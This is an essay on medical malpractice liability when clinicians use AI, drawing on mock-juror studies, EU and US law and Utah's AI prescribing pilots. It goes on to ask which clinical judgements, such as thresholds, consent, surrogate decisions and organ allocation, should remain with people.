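According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient suing for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. Courts judge whether there was a breach by comparing the doctor's conduct with the *standard of care*, the care the law expects of a reasonable professional. That standard used to follow customary practice closely, but it now depends more on what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. It may therefore change as AI becomes common, and a doctor who ignores a widely used tool could one day fall below it.

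A patient could sue the developer instead, but this is usually harder. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why this is so in Britain. The patient must identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the injury, which requires expensive experts. Under the 1987 product liability law, software sold without hardware may not count as a product. Suing a regulator is harder still, because the patient would first have to show that it owed them a duty of care.

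A claim against the clinician needs less evidence than one against the developer. The employer normally pays, under a rule called *vicarious liability*, but only after the patient has shown that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can ask the developer for a contribution, though the developer's contract may rule this out. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician, who absorbs the liability, to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat in a machine.

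*It's still 100% on me* (2026) quotes an American prescribing physician who said liability remained "100% on me" when an AI tool advised on a case. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI developers to be better able to protect themselves from liability.

### The double bind

Doctors also face legal risk when they disagree with the software. The specialist in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example has to choose between a biopsy she thinks is unnecessary and the risk of liability for a late cancer diagnosis.

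Suppose 100 patients each have a thyroid nodule that a doctor thinks is harmless but the AI flags as probable cancer, and the AI is right about three of them. Accepting every flag leads to 97 unnecessary biopsies, and overriding every flag leads to three late diagnoses. Overriding is better for the patients as a group if a late diagnosis is less than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (97/3). Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so a late diagnosis may well be less harmful than that.

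But the specialist may also think about lawsuits, and patients probably sue more often over a late cancer diagnosis than over an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose a late diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a biopsy for the patient, but the threat of a lawsuit makes it 40 times as bad for the specialist. She will then order all 100 biopsies, although the patients would be better off with none.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

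Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. American adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023.

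| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The doctor was rated higher when her dose matched the AI's advice, whether or not the dose was standard. Matching the advice raised her rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 in 2023, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7 points in 2020 and 0.3 in 2023. These ratings suggest that rejecting unusual advice from AI gives doctors little protection, although legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following it.

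The advantage of agreeing with the AI shrank by about two-thirds in three years. People knew more about AI's mistakes by 2023, which may explain some of the drop, but the two samples may also have differed. Attitudes may have changed again since then.

German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians. When the AI recommended standard care, the physicians rated accepting its advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Doctors who judge other doctors therefore seem to have a similar preference for accepting such advice.

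Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as mock jurors. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* When AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

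Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Some participants learned the software's false omission rate, the share of its "no bleed" results that are wrong. Among those who also read that the AI had missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient. A hospital that knows this rate for its software can therefore use it in a doctor's defence, which gives the hospital a legal reason to measure it.

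The order of work also affected how people judged the radiologist. In a later experiment, 282 people judged a case in which AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the AI's alert. This fell to 53% if she read it both before and after the alert, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If AI flags 10% of scans, reading only those a second time adds about 10% to the number of readings.

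These participants read short summaries, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or talking with other jurors. Most real claims also settle before trial. The results still suggest which way the double bind pushes doctors. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said that if a doctor wrongly disagrees with AI, "this will be used against you". He expects the resulting caution to lead to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

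### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) studied a similar problem in accidents outside medicine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

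One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped start the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

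Her idea fits some medical cases better than others. It fits a physician who approves a lisinopril renewal without recent kidney tests. The physician has the authority to refuse but no information that would give her a reason to. If the patient is injured, the physician's signature makes it look as though she had more control than she did.

The thyroid specialist is in a different position because she has examined the patient and can form her own opinion. If she accepts an alarm she believes is false, she deserves some of the blame, even if fear of a lawsuit influenced her. The radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had found is also in a different position, since the software worked. The mock jurors may have judged her too harshly, but they were not blaming her for the machine's mistake.

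The case in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed is a better test. Half of the participants still found against the radiologist, about as many as when there was no AI, so the software's failure did not significantly reduce her blame, even though it may have made her less careful. But participants judged only the radiologist, so the results don't show how jurors would divide blame among her, the hospital and the developer.

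The last person to sign a harmful decision does not always take the blame. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches and were the last to sign, but patients sued the company. The person who signs is less likely to be blamed when outsiders can see who designed the process and profited from it.

Experiments on how people divide blame have also had mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants assigned more responsibility to the human member of a team when the other member was an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in four invented cases of harm involving AI, such as one about a faulty weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI itself.

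An AI system can't be held legally liable, because it can't be a defendant or pay anyone. When Nguyen and colleagues told participants this, many moved some of the AI's share of the blame to its user or to the victim rather than to the company that had deployed it. They did so in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. A patient who asks software for a prescription is both the user and the possible victim, so the patient could end up with blame that would otherwise fall on the AI.

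### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duty of oversight on organisations. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave a radiologist ten seconds per scan could be breaking the rules even if she signed every report.

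These duties do not apply yet. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act gives injured patients no right to compensation.

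The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It removes several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe. Software counts as a product, and a developer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is too complex for the patient to prove it. Developers in most member states can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The directive doesn't cover software already on the market, and the United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU law.

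Some American states have passed laws on how health insurers make decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Both laws seem to rule out rejecting unread claims in batches, but neither sets a minimum time for review.

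Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between an AI system's developer and the organisation that deploys it, according to how much each contributed. The rule covers discrimination claims over important decisions that such systems influence, so it would not help a patient whose bleed was missed.

### What the Utah agreements waive

Utah's agreements with AI companies limit the state's own enforcement but do not change patients' rights. According to Holland & Knight, the state's Division of Professional Licensing has promised not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the companies and some of their clinicians. The promise covers only the service that each agreement describes.

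- For Nolla Health, which prescribes acne treatments, the rules come from the state's pharmacy, medical and osteopathic laws.
- For August AI, which refills prescriptions, they also include nursing and telehealth laws.
- For Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor exercises, they include the physical therapy and telehealth laws and parts of the pharmacy and medical laws.

Federal law and the ordinary standard of care still apply. A court applying that standard would have to decide whether to compare the software with a reasonable AI system or with a reasonable clinician, a problem that Lawton and colleagues anticipated. A developer may find the clinician standard too strict, but asking for a lower one would amount to admitting that its software is worse than a doctor.

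An injured patient can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. They also can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026) had criticised Doctronic for including such a disclaimer.

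The state has also protected itself. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to cover any claims against the Office and the Division that arise from the pilot. Officials decide which drugs the software can renew and when physicians can stop approving renewals, but the company pays if those decisions lead to such claims. Officials may still be careful because a scandal could end the programme.

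#### A name on a prescription that nobody wrote

Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, which the state presents as a safeguard, although, as HealthDay reported, no person writes them. The Office says each AI prescription in its pilots is issued under the licence of a physician who oversees the system and is the official prescriber. It says physicians approve each refill "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the software.

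Approving a protocol is a different decision from approving a prescription. A physician who sets the rules, reads a sample of cases and can stop the software has much of the control that makes responsibility fair. Engineers have a similar duty, called responsible charge. If the company writes the rules and the physician can't change them, naming the physician mainly gives patients someone to sue. To tell the two arrangements apart, a regulator could ask whether the named physician has ever changed a rule or paused the service, and what happened afterwards.

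The record should at least show whether software chose the treatment. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla's prescriptions are marked as AI-initiated beside the physician's identification number, where a pharmacist or investigator can see it.

#### When the patient gets part of the blame

A patient who forgets to mention kidney disease may share the fault. Under Utah's general rule for negligence, an injured person receives compensation only if the defendants' combined fault is greater than that person's. Suppose jurors want to assign 30% of the fault to the patient, 30% to the company and 40% to the AI. Since they can't assign fault to the AI, they have to reassign its share.

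If jurors assign all of that share of the fault to the company, the patient bears 30% of the total fault and receives $70,000, but if they split it equally, the patient bears 50% and receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors rarely moved fault across such a threshold after learning how much the victim would lose, so jurors may not correct the result.

### Who should pay, and whom that makes careful

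Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, if it falls on someone who can address the cause. Suppose a developer could fix a flaw for $2 million. If it doesn't, the flaw will injure 50 patients at a cost of $100,000 each, or $5 million in total. If doctors and hospitals pay 80% of this, the developer expects to pay $1 million and saves money by leaving the flaw in place. It has a financial reason to fix the flaw only if it expects to pay more than 40% of the total.

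| Proposal | Who becomes more careful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for autonomous decisions | The developer, about testing and updates | Clinics may become careless, and a small company may go bankrupt |
| Hospital pays | The hospital, about buying software and setting workloads | Small hospitals can't investigate a product or bargain with its maker |
| No-fault fund | Nobody in particular, unless contributions rise with injuries | Careful companies may subsidise careless ones |
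| Compulsory insurance | Whoever pays a premium that depends on risk | Insurers have little data on new systems |

The case for developer liability is strongest when no clinician reviews the decision. The maker of the eye-screening system LumineticsCore already accepts liability by contract. This is reasonable because the company chose the threshold for detecting disease, and the clinic's staff can't judge the images. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. That position also protects physicians, but it puts the cost on the developer, who can change the software.

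The developer shouldn't have to pay for every harm that involves its product. If a clinic mixes up two patients' photographs or fails to pass on a referral, only the clinic could have prevented the harm. A contract can separate the clinic's errors from the developer's if the system records what it received and what it returned.

Hospital liability suits software that works alongside clinicians. The hospital chooses the product and decides how many scans each radiologist reads, so it can prevent mistakes that a radiologist can't. Lawton and colleagues think examining the whole system would improve safety more than focusing on one person's negligence. A large hospital could also require the developer to reimburse it for losses caused by defects. But if Sheppard is right about developers' bargaining power, contracts may more often shift costs from the developer to the hospital.

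Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception in American law for companies and users who deploy AI carelessly. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect full compensation from any one defendant at fault, who then has to recover the others' shares. This would protect patients if a developer went bankrupt. But a hospital with 5% of the fault could have to pay the whole bill, giving it a strong reason to avoid software from companies with little money.

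No-fault compensation helps most when nobody can prove why the software failed. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault, and in return patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A similar fund for AI would spare patients the cost of proving a defect. Doctors and developers might also explain mistakes more openly if doing so could not lead to a lawsuit. But if every developer paid the same fee into the fund regardless of its safety record, the fund would give developers no financial reason to fix faults.

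Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that money is available to compensate patients, if the cover is large enough. A policy with a limit of $1 million might pay for one severe injury, but an error repeated across many patients could cause 50. Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the risk through a common insurance pool. The pool could charge each developer according to how often its software injures patients, and each hospital according to how well it tests and supervises the software. This would require reliable reports of injuries, including those that don't lead to lawsuits.

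## Which judgements should stay with people

Paying compensation for an injury doesn't settle whether software should have made the decision. Some decisions may belong with people even if a machine would make them well. The AMA's list of enduring responsibilities treats clinical judgement as a single item, but one medical decision can contain several judgements, and there are four different reasons for keeping them with people:

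- People do it better.
- The judgement turns on values, so facts alone can't settle it.
- Someone must be answerable for it.
- A relationship with another person is part of what the patient needs.

Of the reasons for leaving a judgement to people, only the claim that they make it better is purely about performance, and that claim stops being true once machines do better. A clinic that keeps a physician on a task because she misses less disease than the software should reconsider when new software misses less than she does.

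Public opinion may slow the shift from physicians to software. Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If physicians cause ten deaths where software would cause eight, two more people die if the physicians are kept because of this preference. A health service might still have reason to introduce the software gradually, since a scandal could end its use altogether, but that risk affects only how quickly the change should happen.

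### Choosing a threshold

Suppose software scores 10,000 women for their risk of breast cancer, and 60 of them have the disease. The clinic calls back every woman whose score is above a threshold.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 250 | 500 |
| Women classified correctly | 97.4% | 94.9% |

The high threshold is more accurate only because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, and hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad. The low threshold finds six more cancers and causes 250 more false alarms, about 42 for each extra cancer. It is the better choice if finding one more cancer is worth more than that many false alarms. Researchers could find out how many of the six cancers would have been fatal and how many of the false alarms led to a biopsy, but not how much fear and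 discomfort it is right to cause to save a life.

With better software, the clinic would have better options but would still have to choose between them. Suppose a new version finds 54 cancers with 250 false alarms, which beats the old version at either threshold. The clinic could lower the new version's threshold and find 57 cancers with 500 false alarms. That is about 83 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, and someone would have to decide whether that was worth it.

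The patient has a strong claim to choose the threshold for recall, because she bears the harm of both a missed cancer and a false alarm. The low threshold raises a woman's chance of having a cancer found by 6 in 10,000 and her chance of a false alarm by 250 in 10,000. A woman whose sister died of breast cancer may accept this, while one who has had a painful biopsy may not. But the choice also affects other patients. If each recall takes an hour of staff time, the extra false alarms among 10,000 women take 250 hours that other patients also need.

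Her clinician can explain the options, but may prefer the low threshold for fear of being sued over a missed cancer. The developer understands the trade-off best, but may choose whichever threshold makes its product look good. A health authority can consider all patients and defend its choice in public, but a single threshold won't suit everyone. A sensible division would have the developer publish results at several thresholds, the authority set a default and a range it can afford, and the patient choose within that range.

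### Values in treatment advice

Treatment software can contain value judgements that are harder to see than a threshold. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived without disease and coloured them green, amber or red. But a patient with incurable cancer may prefer three months at home to five months of treatment.

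A patient could still refuse the treatment the software ranks first. But McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine the ranking, instead of coming up only when the patient reacts to it. Otherwise, medicine risks returning to the days when doctors decided what was best for patients, except that a computer would now decide. McDougall does not oppose such software. She thinks a version that took account of each patient's goals could help doctors share decisions with patients, which they often fail to do now.

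*Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a reply to McDougall, objects that she does not distinguish giving advice from making a decision. The distinction matters because a patient who gets a ranked list of treatments can still say no. It matters less if the doctor tends to accept whatever the software ranks first, as we would expect from automation bias.

Newer systems raise the same problem. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. When asked repeatedly, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases.

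Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians, but relying on one model carries the danger of making medical advice too uniform. If 55 of 100 physicians would recommend comfort care and 45 would recommend more treatment, a patient who seeks several opinions will probably hear both recommendations. If every clinic used the same model, she might hear only one. An individual physician might be just as consistent as a model, but the study can't show whether this is true because each physician answered only once.

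In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether four models changed their advice when patients said what mattered to them, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0, so the clinic's choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

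Basu's pilot used only two written cases, and the models rated their own advice. A small change in that advice may also be right if the patient's preference has little bearing on the treatment. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and his coauthors have proposed labels that would disclose the values in clinical AI, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* One label per product may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 scored 4 in Basu's heart case and 3 in the cancer case.

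### Consent

A patient, not her physician, decides whether to consent to an operation. Software can explain the operation in her own language as often as she asks, and may do this better than a surgeon who has only five minutes. But it can't give permission on her behalf. Someone also has to notice if she hasn't understood, or if a relative is putting pressure on her. Noticing this is a skill, so the case for leaving it to people would weaken if software became better at it.

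An explanation can also influence what a patient wants. Basu quotes Allen, Levy and Wilkinson's warning that language models might subtly steer patients who are still working out their own values towards certain ones, though doctors can do this too.

Patients may also not want all the information that AI can offer. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, all the doctors interviewed thought that patients should decide how survival forecasts are used. One said it had to be the patient's choice whether to know how much time was left. That choice would still belong to the patient if the forecasts became more accurate.

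### Predicting the wishes of a patient who can't speak

A patient in a coma can't say whether she wants treatment to continue. In the United States, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. What she would have chosen is partly a factual question, and relatives often get it wrong, even though this seems like a judgement that only someone who loves her should make.

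Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

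Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. Under this rule, they predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

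Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined way to predict a patient's wishes, using surveys to link people's preferences to characteristics such as age and gender. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should not be decided by what similar people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a version that would train a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Her own writing might suggest that she would accept tube feeding, even if most women like her would refuse it.

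The first working predictor used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. According to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), it predicted whether they would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners could. The significance of that figure depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right that often.

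*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of the predictor's developers had earlier criticised the personalised version. Earp's group has not yet tested a full prototype of its own. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted any such predictor in the 18 years since the idea appeared.

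The records that would train a predictor are also poor. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would predict what hospitals planned to do, which may not be what patients wanted. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that records often contain less about the wishes of marginalised patients, so predictions could be least accurate for them. Patients also change their minds, about 30% of them unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

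Even so, the idea seriously challenges the view that decisions about values must go to people. McDougall's argument is meant to protect the patient's values, and a husband can guess those wrong. If husbands were right 68% of the time and software 80%, relying on husbands would give 12 more patients in every 100 the wrong treatment by their own standards. But the patient may have wanted her husband to decide even if he guessed wrong.

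Patients and relatives may disagree about who should have the last word. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using predictors. But a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. People could avoid some of these disputes by recording in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to prevail, an option that Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. Without such instructions, a prediction is best treated as evidence for the family and physician to discuss.

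### Scarce treatment and answerability

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. Without the transplant, Ana will live for a month and Ben for three years. With it, Ana will live for six years and Ben for 13. Ana would get the liver under a rule that puts the sickest patient first, but Ben would get it under a rule that aims to add the most years of life, because he would gain ten years and she would gain about six. Even perfect forecasts of survival would not show which rule is fair.

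People should choose the rule for deciding between patients, but software could apply it. A physician who decides case by case may favour her own patient or the family that argues best, while software can decide similar cases the same way. People still have to check what the software predicts, because the choice of what to predict can also contain a hidden value judgement. One program, for example, ranked patients by the cost of their care instead of how ill they were.

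Legal liability mostly concerns injuries from mistakes or defects, but officials should also answer for choices that harm people without being mistakes. If Ben gets the liver and Ana dies, her family deserves an explanation even if the allocation rule was sound. Someone has to be able to defend the rule in public, hear requests for exceptions and change the rule, but that person doesn't have to approve every match.

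### Empathy and being cared for

Topol cites a review of 15 studies that compared patients' text conversations with chatbots and with clinicians. In 13 of them, patients thought the chatbots showed more empathy, which many people assume will always require a person. He believes the finding matters because patients who perceive empathy have better outcomes.

The studies are strong evidence against the claim that only a person can make a patient feel understood, but the comparison is narrow. A clinician may be answering messages between appointments, while a chatbot has no such time pressure, and text leaves out touch and tone of voice. The studies therefore don't show that software would do better than a good nurse at the bedside.

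A patient can feel understood without being cared for. Suppose a man receives a kind message about his biopsy and later learns that software wrote it and nobody at the clinic had looked at his results. The message may have calmed him, but he could reasonably feel let down, because he took it as a sign that someone was concerned about him. Topol accepts that AI isn't empathetic. Software can detect a missed appointment and phone the man, but as long as it has no feelings, it can't care what happens to him.

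This kind of care is hardest to separate from the medical decision when a physician tells a patient she is dying and they decide together whether to stop treatment.

AI could give clinicians more time for such conversations. If it saves a physician five minutes on each of 20 visits a day, she gains 100 minutes. Her clinic could use that time to make each visit longer or to add five 20-minute visits with other patients. Topol fears that administrators will add patients, and he wants clinicians to bargain for longer visits.

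### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. One argument for such a right is that a person can notice when a system has gone wrong. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when an official looked into it. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws in human judgement don't by themselves justify using machines.

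Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, who recounts Taylor's case, tests four possible justifications for the right:

- It would make decisions more accurate.
- It would let people take part and hear reasons.
- It would make the state reason properly about each individual.
- It would prevent wider harms, such as too much power for governments and large companies.

Huq finds that none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. Machines are sometimes more accurate, for example, and individuals acting separately are badly placed to restrain a powerful institution. Machines can also spare people embarrassment. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". He instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least sound training data and performance that meets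 common industry standards.

Huq does not extend this to ethical decisions because he thinks machines will be unable to make them for the foreseeable future. That claim looks weaker now that language models answer medical dilemmas much as physicians do. A better reason to exclude ethical decisions is that being able to produce a plausible answer does not give a machine the authority to choose for other people.

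Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the right in Article 22 has secured neither accurate decisions nor individual dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. An official who hurriedly confirms the machine's answer may not help the applicant.

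*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge AI decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for housing assistance. Software would wrongly refuse 100 of them, and officials deciding every case without it would wrongly refuse 300. If 70 of the 100 challenge the software's refusal and officials correct 60 of those errors, 40 people remain wrongly refused.

The benefit depends on people knowing they can object and having time to do it. According to the families who sued UnitedHealth, very few of its patients appealed. The housing agency should therefore also check a sample of the refusals that nobody challenges.

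### Research money and public risk

Science funders face a similar choice of values. Suppose AI forecasts that one project has a 60% chance of producing a treatment that saves 500 lives, and another has a 5% chance of producing one that saves 20,000. The expected number of lives saved is 300 for the first and 1,000 for the second. A funder that wants the highest expected number should choose the second, even though that project will probably fail. A third project, on prime numbers, may never save anyone. Better forecasts would help, but the funder would still have to decide how much risk to take and how much knowledge is worth for its own sake. A public funder also has to justify its choice to taxpayers.

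Suppose a town's flood wall has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a higher wall costing $50 million would halve that. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one failure would fall from about 26% to 14%. Engineers and software can calculate this reduction, but the people who would pay for the wall and live behind it should decide whether the lower risk is worth the money.

The public shouldn't have to settle every technical question, though. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the tool was highly effective, and that community pressure led the city to return to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes per attempt. Residents were entitled to a say in how much risk to accept and which homes to put first. But which pipes were defective was mainly a factual question, and such questions should normally go to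 the better predictor.

The table applies the four reasons to these and other judgements.

| Judgement | Main reason to keep it with people | Would better AI weaken that reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting disease in a scan | People do it better, where that is still true | Yes |
| Setting a screening threshold | Values | No, but it would offer better options |
| Consenting to treatment | The patient's own values | No |
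| Checking that a patient has understood | People do it better | Yes |
| Choosing care for a patient who can't speak | The patient's values and her family relationships | Partly, by predicting her wishes better |
| Choosing the rule for scarce organs | Values and answerability | No |
| Applying that rule to ordinary cases | People do it better, where that is still true | Yes |
| Telling a patient that she is dying | Relationship | Partly, if she mainly wants clear and kind words |
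| Hearing a challenge to a decision | Answerability | Partly, because there would be fewer errors to correct |
| Deciding which research to fund | Values and answerability | No, but it would improve the forecasts |
| Deciding how much risk the public should bear | Values and answerability | No, but it would improve the estimates |
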